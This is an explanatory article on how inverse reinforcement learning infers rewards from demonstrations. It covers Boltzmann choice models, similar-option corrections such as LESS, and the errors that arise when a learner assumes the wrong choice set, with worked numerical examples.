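# What a Demonstration Says About Options the Demonstrator Never Considered

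## What a reward learner reads into a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each course of behaviour by how good it is, and software searches for behaviour that scores well. An IRL system instead starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. The person or agent who produced the behaviour is the demonstrator, and the system that infers the reward function is the learner (many papers say "robot" or "agent"). A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions.

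To infer aims from behaviour, the learner needs an assumption about how the two connect. It usually assumes that the demonstrator did something at least roughly better, by the demonstrator's own aims, than anything else they could have done. In most methods, the alternatives include options the demonstrator never considered, and the learner treats the failure to take them as evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

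### Why infer a reward at all

People are bad at writing reward functions by hand. A standard textbook example is a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up some dirt. The best strategy under that rule is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Having the machine copy a human avoids this, but copying only works in situations like the ones the human was in.

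The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed IRL as a problem in 1998. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) divide it into reward learning and apprenticeship learning. In reward learning, the reward function is itself of interest, as when a poker program models an opponent who favors certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the machine has to do the task itself. Here, they argue that a reward function is generally the most succinct, robust and transferable description of the task, because the learner can compute a new plan from it when the environment changes.

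Transfer is also why unconsidered options matter. A learner with a good map will eventually have to rank options that its demonstrator had never heard of, using a reward function it inferred partly from the demonstrator not picking them.

### Choice sets, grounding and the Boltzmann formula

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put most kinds of human feedback into a single format. They treat a piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, the choice set C. A grounding function, ψ, then maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. They need this function because a reward function only scores trajectories, and much of what people do to robots is not a trajectory.

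Suppose a person hits a robot's off switch, from a choice set of hitting it or leaving it alone. The grounding translates hitting the switch into what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still until time runs out. It translates leaving the switch alone into the trajectory the robot was about to carry out. The learner can now conclude that the first trajectory probably has the higher reward, although nobody has told it anything about rewards. A demonstration needs no translation because it is already a trajectory.

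The last ingredient is a model of how the person chooses. For a demonstration d and a candidate reward function r, it is

P(d | r, C) = exp(β r(d)) / Σ exp(β r(c)),

where the sum runs over every option c in the choice set. A chooser who follows this formula is Boltzmann-rational, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability piles up on the best options. The learner multiplies its prior belief in each candidate reward function by this likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which is just Bayes' rule.

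As β goes to infinity, the formula becomes a hard constraint that r(d) must be at least as large as r(c) for every c in C. This eliminates any candidate reward function that gives some option in C a higher reward than d.

The numerator of the formula concerns only what the demonstrator did. Everything about what the demonstrator passed up is in the denominator, including any claim about options they never considered. The learner observes d but not C, so whoever builds the system has to supply C. If they add an option to C, the numerator stays the same, while the denominator grows a lot under reward functions that rate the new option highly and hardly at all under those that rate it poorly. The first group therefore becomes less probable relative to the second, even though the demonstrator hasn't done anything new.

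### Two options on show, or all of them and none on show

In a comparison, a person looks at two trajectories and says which is better. The person may judge badly, but the choice set is explicit, and the denominator has two terms, one for each trajectory.

A demonstration doesn't come with a list of the options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues say that this choice set is implicit, and they take it to be every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. The set grows very quickly with the length of the route, and a route through twenty junctions with two exits each is one of 1,048,576 possible routes. In the limit of perfect rationality, the learner gets 1,048,575 inequalities between rewards from one such route, compared with one inequality from a single comparison.

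Most of the appeal of demonstrations comes from those extra inequalities. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a rug lies between an agent and its goal. In their comparison, a person chooses between a trajectory across the rug and one around it. The answer eliminates the reward functions on which walking on the rug is good, but it gives the learner no information about the goal, because both trajectories reach it. A demonstration of the route around the rug eliminates the same reward functions. It also eliminates those on which the goal is bad, since some alternatives never reach the goal, and those that favour a dirty rug, since some alternatives graze the rug's edge. Nobody showed the demonstrator any of these alternatives. It is reasonable to assume that a person in a world with one rug and one goal has noticed that the agent could fail to reach the goal,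 but assuming that a person has noticed the alternatives in a city's road network or a supermarket is a much stronger assumption.

Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit set lets the designer rely on the human to optimise over options too numerous to list, but "we may get it wrong", and then the inferred reward gets worse. The benefit also depends on the human having actually optimised over those options. The options that a demonstrator had in mind form the consideration set. Any option in the learner's choice set but outside the consideration set is an unconsidered option, and the human did no optimising over it.

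### A walker who has never heard of the tunnel

A small example shows the size of the effect. A walker crosses town by a scenic path. The learner considers two hypotheses about the walker's reward function, Speed and Scenery, and initially treats them as equally likely. It assumes β = 1, and its map has three routes.

| Route | Reward if Speed | exp(reward) | Reward if Scenery | exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
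| Scenic path | 1 | 2.72 | 2 | 7.39 |
| Main road | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Tunnel | 3 | 20.09 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first choice set contains only the path and the main road. The path has likelihood 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731 under Speed and 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.731 under Scenery. These are equal because the path's reward is exactly one unit higher than the road's under both hypotheses, so the learner's beliefs stay at 50:50 after it observes the walk.

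The tunnel is on the learner's map, but the walker has never heard of it. When the learner includes it in the choice set, the likelihood of the path falls to 2.72 / 23.80 = 0.114 under Speed, but only to 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665 under Scenery. Belief in Scenery therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.114) = 0.85. The two-route calculation showed that the considered options contribute nothing to this shift, so all of the evidence comes from the option the walker never considered.

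Suppose the walker was in fact in a hurry and correctly took the faster of the two routes they knew. The learner is now 85% confident that they were out for the view. More walks make this error worse if the learner treats each morning's walk as an independent observation: its belief in Scenery rises to 0.97 after the second identical walk and 0.995 after the third.

The error causes harm when the learner acts on it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner with uncertain beliefs does best to plan for the average of its candidate reward functions, weighted by how strongly it believes each one. On that average, the path and the tunnel tie at 1.5 before the walk, but afterwards the path scores 1.85 and the tunnel 0.44. So a navigation assistant built this way would keep the hurried walker out of the tunnel, the route that would have helped most, because the walker didn't know about it.

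### Where the assumption came from

The exponential formula is older than machine learning. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior* in 1959. According to Decision Science News, the book's central axiom implies that if every alternative has a positive strength, the probability of choosing one is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that writing each strength as the exponential of a utility turns this rule into the logit model, which economists use constantly. Setting utility to β times reward gives the formula that reward learners use.

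Under the axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability of choosing it from a subset that contains it, times the probability that the choice lands in that subset. For the walker, this product is 0.731 × 0.156 under Speed and 0.731 × 0.910 under Scenery. The 0.731 comes from the choice between path and road and cancels when the two products are compared, leaving 0.156 and 0.910, the probabilities of not taking the tunnel.

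Luce's rule also has an equivalent form that makes its psychological claim clearer. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option has a fixed value plus a random error, and that people pick the option with the highest total. Yellott's *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proved that, once the data include choices among three options, this process reproduces Luce's rule only if the errors follow the double exponential distribution, a bell-like curve. Under this form of the model, the walker forms an impression of the tunnel each morning and finds it less attractive than the path, which is impossible for a walker who doesn't know the tunnel exists.

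None of this was a problem for choice theorists using Luce's theory. In the datasets that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe, every observation records both the chosen option and the menu it was chosen from, and often an experimenter wrote the menu. IRL uses the same formula but has no record of the menu, so the designer fills one in, usually with everything that was physically possible. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also discuss versions of the rule in which the chooser first discards some options and the sum runs only over the rest. The formula can therefore handle a small consideration set, provided somebody knows which options were in it.

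The first IRL algorithms, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal instead of using Luce's rule. They described the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal. In every state, the demonstrated action must lead to an expected future at least as valuable as any other action would (Songhwai Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides). This is the β → ∞ constraint, applied to actions instead of whole trajectories.

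Far too many reward functions satisfy the condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that separate the observed behaviour as widely as possible from the alternatives. This gets rid of useless answers, but it also strengthens the assumption, because the algorithm now looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin, rather than just as good.

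Ramachandran and Amir softened the optimality requirement in 2007. In their model, the demonstrator picks an action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where α is the same parameter as β and Q* is the total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally. They cite as an advantage that the expert need not be infallible. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is the special case of theirs in which the learner sees a complete and optimal policy and expects beforehand that most rewards are close to zero.

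Because Q* values assume "acting perfectly ever after," an option the demonstrator never considered also affects how the learner interprets earlier choices. Suppose the left exit at a junction leads, two streets later, to the tunnel. Under Speed, the Q* value of turning left includes the tunnel's reward, so a walker who turns right provides evidence against Speed, even though nobody can see the tunnel from that junction. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments couldn't have exposed this because neither of their simulated demonstrators was missing an action that the learner believed it had. One stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

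A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the version that most later work builds on. In its model, the probability of a path is the exponential of the path's reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all paths. The reward is a weighted total of path features such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns. To learn the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them by the difference between the features of the paths people took and the average features of all paths, weighted by each path's probability under the model. That average comes from the denominator, so it includes paths nobody took. If the current weights give routes through a tunnel a high reward and no driver ever uses it, each step lowers the weights on whatever features those routes have more of than the routes people took. The algorithm does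 not account for the possibility that the drivers didn't know about the tunnel.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles and a road network of over 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip it had not seen before, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real one, on average. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The model predicted routes well, but this is weak evidence that the inferred weights are what drivers care about. For one thing, taxi drivers know their city unusually well. Also, a learner that mistakes ignorance of a road for dislike of it will make the same predictions as one that gets the reason right, for as long as the drivers stay ignorant. Ziebart and colleagues do guarantee that the learner performs as well as the demonstrators on the demonstrated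 task, whatever the true weights are. But this doesn't guarantee that the weights are correct, and the case for inferring rewards was that they would carry over to new situations.

In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than all possible paths, mostly to save computing time and partly to limit routes that go round in circles. So the first large-scale application of maximum-entropy IRL used a hand-picked choice set, and the reasons for picking it had nothing to do with which paths the drivers considered.

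### Settling for nearly the best

There is an obvious reply to all of this, which is that β exists precisely because people aren't perfect. Jeon and colleagues make that reply precise. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they accept an option that is good enough instead of hunting for the best. They model this as a person whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε:

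average reward = (highest reward in C) − ε.

Many probability distributions over the choice set satisfy that equation. Jeon and colleagues select the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies it, because it adds no further assumptions about the person. It is a standard result that this distribution is given by the Boltzmann formula, with β determined by the size of ε. A small shortfall means a large β. β is zero when the shortfall is as big as that of someone choosing at random, and negative when the person does worse than random.

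This justification explains why the exponential form is a sensible default when all you know about a person is roughly how well they do. But it doesn't help much with options the person never considered. The shortfall is measured against the best option in C, whether or not the person knows about it, and the probability is spread over every member of C. Someone who stops looking once they find a decent route never evaluates the remaining ones, and nothing in the derivation corresponds to stopping.

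*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a sharper version of this objection. An agent that chooses in exact proportion to the exponential of reward would have to know the exact reward of every option. On that view, the Boltzmann model describes somebody who has complete knowledge but chooses noisily, which isn't bounded rationality at all. The difference may not matter much when a demonstrator slips now and then among familiar options, but it matters a great deal when the demonstrator never considered one of the options.

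The reply can fail badly in the walker's case. Suppose a hurried walker judges the routes they know perfectly, and so takes the path every day and earns 1. Choosing at random among the path, the road and the tunnel would earn an average of (1 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1.33. The satisficing calculation therefore rates the walker as worse than random and assigns them a negative β. The model fails to distinguish someone who makes no mistakes but lacks a fact from someone who deliberately chooses badly.

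The Boltzmann model is still the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between answers, and reports that practitioners usually fix one β for the overall noisiness of the feedback. A wrong β can be fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a demonstrator is more or less random than the learner assumes, the behaviour fits the true reward function multiplied by a constant, which leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged.

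Adjusting β doesn't correct an error in the choice set. The walk favours Scenery at every positive value of β if the set includes the tunnel, and favours neither hypothesis at any value if it doesn't. A designer can weaken the false inference by lowering β, and at β = 0.1 belief in Scenery is only 0.53. But at that setting the learner would also learn almost nothing from a choice between two routes that the walker knew about.

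## Three similar routes and one different route: how counting alternatives changes the reading

The Boltzmann formula sums over the options in the choice set, so a learner's conclusions depend on what the designer counts as one option, even when everyone agrees on what the demonstrator could have done.

### Odds that ignore every other option

The ratio of the probabilities of two options, a and b, is exp(β(r(a) − r(b))), because their shared denominator cancels. This ratio doesn't depend on the other options in the choice set, a property choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A third option can therefore take probability away from a and b only in proportion to what each already had.

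The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic counterexample to Luce's rule in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. When only one bus runs, the traveller takes it 60% of the time and the train 40%. The traveller doesn't care about colour, so when all three buses run, the train should still get 40% and each bus 20%. Luce's rule can't produce these numbers because it keeps each bus 1.5 times as likely as the train, which gives the three buses 82% between them and the train 18%. Economists who estimate choice models call this the duplicates problem.

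*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into robotics. Suppose two equally good routes go around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann formula gives the left route a probability of 0.5. If we add two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there, the left route's probability drops to 0.25.

The copies also distort what a learner infers from a walk. Say the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: the walker is indifferent between the sides, or the walker prefers left by one unit of reward. With β = 1, its belief in the preference for left after one walk is:

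| Observed walk | Choice set of two routes | Choice set of four routes |
|---|---|---|
| The left route | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| One of the right-hand routes | 0.35 | 0.41 |

With the extra routes, walking left is stronger evidence that the demonstrator prefers left, and walking right is weaker evidence against that preference.

### Crowded regions of a continuous space

A designer could delete a few copied routes from a map, but a robot arm carrying a mug past a laptop has a continuous range of options. It can pass the laptop at any distance within reach, with any number of small wobbles on the way. The sum in the denominator becomes an integral over a continuous space, and Bobu and colleagues point out that trajectories don't fill this space evenly. Those near a joint's limit or through a narrow gap have few neighbours, while others have many.

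The crowded regions weigh more in the denominator simply because they contain more trajectories. Someone showing the arm how to pass the laptop probably chose only a side and a rough distance. But when the choice set includes every possible trajectory, as it does for Jeon and colleagues, the formula counts each slight variant as a separate option that the person turned down.

It also isn't obvious how to count options evenly. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that in a continuous space the formula needs a reference measure, which sets how much each region counts before rewards are considered. Choosing this measure is an extra modelling decision. For instance, a measure that is uniform over the arm's joint angles is generally not uniform over its hand positions.

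Ziebart and colleagues gave a discrete example of this in 2008, with three equally good paths from A to B. Their maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model applies the formula separately at each junction, so it gives 50% to one path and 25% to each of the other two, which share an exit from A. Its probabilities for the trip back are different. Ziebart and colleagues saw equal probability for equal reward as an advantage of their model. It is an advantage if the three paths are really different, but if the two that share an exit are nearly the same road, 50/25/25 is more sensible, although the junction model reaches it by accident.

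Transport researchers have dealt with this for decades, because routes through a city overlap so much. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) describes path-size logit, a common correction from 1999 that adjusts a route's utility for its overlap with other routes in the choice set. In the usual version, three routes that overlap completely each count as a third of a route. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (Qian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to shared e-bike trips, using observed routes and shortest paths as the choice set. It reports that the field has no consensus on how to build such a set.

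Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. The analyst doesn't observe which paths a traveller considered, and a generated set can bias the results unless the analysis corrects for how it was generated. Recursive logit avoids this by modelling a route as a series of choices between roads, which covers every path without listing any. Tran and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions, recursive logit uses the same recursion as maximum-entropy IRL. But according to *A perturbed utility route choice model*, the basic version still has IIA at the level of whole routes, so covering every path doesn't solve the counting problem.

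### Dividing by the density

Bobu and colleagues built their alternative on the attribute rule, which Gul and colleagues had proposed for the bus example. Under this rule, a person first picks an attribute, such as being a bus, and then picks an option that has it, using a Luce-type formula at both steps. If the bus attribute is worth 3 and the train attribute 2, a person picks a bus 60% of the time, however many buses there are.

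The new model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), uses a trajectory's features, such as its distance from the laptop, as its attribute. Trajectories with identical features would then count as one option and share its probability. Exact matches are too strict a test in a continuous space, so LESS uses a degree of similarity instead:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

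Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) its features and R the reward. The integral adds up how similar ξ is to every trajectory ξ′ in the space, so it measures how crowded that region is. The similarity function is a Gaussian kernel:

s(x, ξ′) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−‖x − φ(ξ′)‖² / (2σ²))

Similarity is highest when two routes' features match and falls as the features diverge, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. If the three right-hand routes are perfect copies, each has three times the density of the left one. The left route's probability returns to 0.5, each right-hand route gets one sixth, and the learner's beliefs again match the two-route column of the table.

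With a finite sample of distinct trajectories, LESS turns back into the Boltzmann model if σ is tiny, because each trajectory is then similar only to itself, or if σ is huge, because all of them are then equally similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes a sample of trajectories most likely under the estimated density. Their printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, a term that grows without limit as σ shrinks, so a working version has to drop that term or set a minimum value for σ.

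The choice of features matters at least as much. Gul and colleagues argue that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, not on the physical objects. A red bus and a yellow bus are different options to a traveller who cares about colour. In LESS, the designer chooses the features and may not know which options the demonstrator regards as different.

### Thirty-seven people and an obstacle

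To test either model on people, you need to know how much they like each route to begin with, which Bobu and colleagues measured in a control trial. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each remaining person saw one of two grids with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route. The control grid had mirror-image left and right routes, plus a longer one through the obstacle to catch people who weren't paying attention. The experimental grid added two more right-hand routes with the same length and number of turns.

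In the control trial, 47.5% of people went left. From this, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% will go left in the experimental trial, while LESS predicts 47.5% again. The actual figure was 41%.

The experimental trial had 37 participants, so 41% is about 15 people. Boltzmann predicts 8 or 9, and LESS predicts 17 or 18. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (chi-square test, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). This is decent evidence that people don't count near-copies separately, but weaker evidence for LESS in particular, since 37 people are too few to tell 41% from 47.5%. The study also didn't test the kernel, because Bobu and colleagues set the densities directly, to one and three. Participants slightly favoured one of the right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

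For demonstrations, the bigger limitation is that every participant saw all the routes drawn on the screen, which a demonstrator doesn't.

### What the learner concludes

Bobu and colleagues then tested inference in simulation. In a grid world with two objects, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, LESS and Boltzmann, using eight reward functions for staying near the objects or away from them. Each model inferred the true reward function better than the other when it had generated the demonstrations itself. You would expect this of most pairs of models, so the user study is still the main evidence that LESS suits real people.

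The simulations are more useful for showing how the models go wrong. A Boltzmann learner learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region, as in the table above. In one example, most of the demonstrations were in a sparse region and stayed away from both objects, while two were in a more crowded region and passed closer to the lower object. The Boltzmann learner gave those two almost no weight and assigned a high probability to the demonstrator wanting to avoid both objects. LESS split the probability between that and indifference to the lower object. The Boltzmann learner happened to be right, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it would have been confidently wrong if the two closer passes had been in the sparse region.

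Bobu and colleagues also simulated people who judged similarity partly by two features the learner didn't have, the route's average horizontal and vertical position. LESS still beat Boltzmann. They are cautious about this result, because if a hidden feature made every option look different to a person, their choices would approach the Boltzmann model.

In the last tests, twelve people guided a real robot arm while it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Nobody can compute the integral over every trajectory such an arm could take, so the learner treats a sample of them as the choice set. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the learner's conclusions from a single demonstration varied between samples.

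On the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model when the sample had 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and there was no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. On the task of avoiding the person's body, the models differed only at 1,000. So with a small sample, a Boltzmann learner's inferences about a person can depend quite heavily on which alternatives the software happened to draw.

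When the learner pooled all twelve demonstrations, the result reversed and Boltzmann was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few of the twelve are likely to land in sparse regions, and those few dominate the Boltzmann inference whichever sample it uses. Consistency of this kind doesn't make the inference accurate, and the arm tests can't show which model was closer to the participants' true reward functions because nobody knew what those were.

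### Duplicates among options on show

Showing people their options doesn't remove the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a menu of three answers, two of them interchangeable. If 60% of people prefer the interchangeable kind and 40% prefer the other answer, the two copies get 30% of the choices each and the other answer gets 40%. A reward model that assumes Luce's rule then scores the other answer ln(4/3) higher than either copy, even though most people prefer the interchangeable kind.

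They found the same failure in a trained reward model. Their annotators, simulated with GPT-4, preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. After training on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it did worse than guessing.

Pairwise comparisons are safer, but near-copies can still distort what is learned from them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-copies of answers to a set of pairwise comparisons can substantially change the reward function that the standard method learns. That method ranks answers by their average win rate against everything else in the dataset, so extra copies of one answer shift the averages of the others. Their fix weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that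 is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so near-copies split a weight between them. In a test on descriptions of Paris, with simulated annotators who disagreed about the importance of food, art and romance, adding copies moved the standard method's top score from romance to art, while the weighted version's results barely changed.

### An argument for keeping the exponential

Pitis derives the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax, from axioms about how an agent should choose between actions. The axiom that carries the independence property is Policy IIA, which requires the ratio of two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference d between their values. Write that ratio as ψ(d). With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

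ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).

If better actions must also get higher probabilities, the only solution is ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, which is the Boltzmann formula. The argument needs at least three actions, so IIA alone doesn't imply the exponential form when there are only two. A companion axiom, Value IIA, ties an action's probability to how much value the agent would lose without that action. It determines what having a choice is worth to the agent, and it isn't needed to derive the Boltzmann formula.

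The route example counts against Policy IIA as an assumption about people choosing between similar routes. It doesn't refute this theorem, which is conditional on its axioms. Pitis accepts that Policy IIA fails for similar options, and gives the example of a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%.

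The axioms are also prescriptive, since Pitis uses them to say what an agent should do, not to describe human choice. They may justify building a robot that chooses this way, but they give a learner no reason to believe that its demonstrator does. They also apply to the actions available in one state, and Pitis leaves open whether the same independence follows for whole trajectories, such as the routes in the example.

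For similar options, Pitis recommends nested logit, which sorts the options into groups. In an example from *Learning Correlated Reward Models (2025)*, someone first chooses between cats and dogs, and then between breeds of dog. If the routes are grouped into left and right, one parameter sets how much a group's probability rises with the number of routes in it. At one extreme, left has a probability of 0.25, as in the Boltzmann model, and at the other it has 0.5. The 41% in the user study would put people about a quarter of the way from counting the three right-hand routes as one to counting them in full. However, someone has to choose the groups, just as someone has to choose the features for LESS.

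### Still assuming that every option was in play

LESS reweights the alternatives in the denominator but doesn't remove any of them. A trajectory the demonstrator never considered keeps a positive weight, and the learner still treats it as an option the demonstrator rejected.

Correcting for similar routes can make the error about unconsidered options worse. Suppose the hurried walker who has never heard of the tunnel has a map showing three near-identical scenic paths, the main road and the tunnel, and takes one of the scenic paths. The probability a Boltzmann learner assigns to the walker wanting scenery rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If LESS treats the three paths as perfect copies and the other routes as distinct, that probability rises to 0.85 instead. The copies had been weakening the false inference because they add more to the denominator under Scenery than under Speed, and LESS removes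 that effect. The tunnel keeps its full weight because it isn't similar to any other route on the map.

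## A shopper who did not notice the cheaper packet: wrong guesses about the options considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain one that holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet, so she buys it. The robot assumes she saw both and infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

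One purchase supports all three conclusions because the packets differ in all three ways, and the robot can't tell which difference mattered. If it later did her shopping, it would apply these preferences to every other shelf.

The robot can learn nothing about the shopper's taste in peanuts from the purchase, because she considered only one packet and would have picked it under any reward function. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), an economics paper, describes the two extremes. If a person's choice set contains every feasible option, we can infer that they prefer what they took to all the rest, but if it contains a single option, we can infer nothing about their preferences from the choice.

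Freedman and colleagues call this error "choice set misspecification", meaning that the learner assumes one choice set while the demonstrator chose from another. Its causes include limited attention and limited ability.

### Five ways for two choice sets to differ

C_H is the demonstrator's real choice set, and C_R is the learner's guess at that set. C_R is unrelated to what the robot itself can do.

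If the demonstrator does something outside C_R, the learner can tell at once that its guess was wrong, because its model gave that behaviour a probability of zero. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on a safe default policy. The Boltzmann formula gives every option in C_R a positive probability under every reward function, so a choice inside C_R does not reveal a wrong guess in this way, and the learner updates its beliefs as usual.

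This check can never detect options the demonstrator did not consider. Including them makes C_R too large, so the demonstrator's choice won't fall outside it. The check therefore gives no protection to a learner that counts every feasible trajectory as an option.

Freedman and colleagues sort the undetected errors by how the two sets overlap and by which of them contain the best option, the one with the highest true reward across both sets.

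| Learner's set compared with the demonstrator's | Best option is in both sets | Best option is only in the learner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, and entirely inside it | A1 | Impossible |
| Larger, and contains all of it | A2 | B2 |
| Overlapping, with each set missing something | A3 | B3 |

One cell of the table is impossible because a learner whose set lies entirely inside the demonstrator's has no options that the demonstrator lacks. The table also leaves out cases where only the demonstrator has the best option. A demonstrator who chooses perfectly would take that option, and the learner would see a choice it had treated as impossible.

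The peanut shopper belongs in B2, assuming she would have preferred the cheap packet if she had seen it. The hurried walker does too, since the tunnel was the fastest route. If the walker had loved scenery instead, the tunnel would have been the worst of the three routes, and the same error would be a case of A2. The learner's belief in Scenery would still rise from 0.50 to 0.85, but the rise would bring it closer to the truth, even though the walker never rejected the tunnel.

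This is why the position of the best option matters so much. In all three A classes, the demonstration is at least as good as everything in the learner's set, even if the demonstrator never checked. In B2 and B3, the learner's set contains a better option, and the learner treats the demonstrator's failure to choose it as evidence against the true reward function.

### Four worlds with lava

To measure the harm from wrong guesses, Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrators in four 20×20 gridworlds. Each demonstrator starts in the top left corner and can move one square at a time in any of eight directions. An episode ends when the demonstrator reaches the goal in the bottom right corner, or after 35 steps. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava it crosses, whether it reaches the goal, and the number of steps it takes. The learner knows that the weight on the goal is 2.0 but doesn't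 know the weights on lava and steps, and starts with a uniform prior over them.

For each world, Freedman and colleagues built a master set of every trajectory that is optimal under at least one candidate reward function. For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets from this master set, for a total of 24 runs per class over the four worlds. In each run, the demonstrator picked the best trajectory in C_H. The learner interpreted that trajectory once using C_H and once using C_R, and each time planned for the resulting average reward function.

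Regret is the true reward of the plan based on C_H minus that of the plan based on C_R. It therefore compares the learner with one that knows the real choice set but may still be quite uncertain about the true reward. Regret is negative when the wrong set happens to produce the better plan.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
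| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong choice set often didn't shift the learner's beliefs enough to change its plan. The large average in B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst B3 run had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst run in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

That single run accounts for half of the total regret in B3, and the standard error of the B3 average is about 1.3. The experiment is good evidence that B3 can go very badly wrong, but it gives only a rough estimate of B3's average regret. The B2 average is also less than two standard errors from zero.

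### How the learner arrives at the opposite of the truth

In one of the failures that Freedman and colleagues describe, the true reward function penalises both lava and time. The demonstrator considers only two trajectories, both poor, and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava.

In the B2 version, the learner's set contains both of these trajectories and several others, some of which are shorter than the demonstration but cross the same amount of lava. The learner wrongly infers that the demonstrator prefers long trajectories, but still correctly infers that they most likely dislike lava.

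In the B3 version, the learner's set leaves out the trajectory the demonstrator rejected. The demonstration is the longest trajectory in that set and crosses the most lava, so the learner infers that the demonstrator wants to travel as far and cross as much lava as possible.

A smaller example shows where the evidence comes from. A demonstrator who dislikes lava knows two routes, one crossing 3 squares of lava and one crossing 4, and takes the route with 3. Another route crosses only 2 squares, but the demonstrator has never considered it. The learner starts out undecided between two hypotheses: each square of lava costs one unit of reward, or each square earns one. With β = 1, its beliefs after the demonstration are:

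| Routes in the learner's set, by squares of lava | Type of error | Belief that the demonstrator dislikes lava |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | None | 0.73 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | B2 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | B3 | 0.27 |

The demonstrator turned down the route with 4 squares, which is the learner's only real evidence that the demonstrator dislikes lava. The route with 2 squares provides equally strong but false evidence in the other direction. The two pieces of evidence cancel out if the learner's set includes both routes, but if it includes only the route with 2 squares, the learner has only the false evidence.

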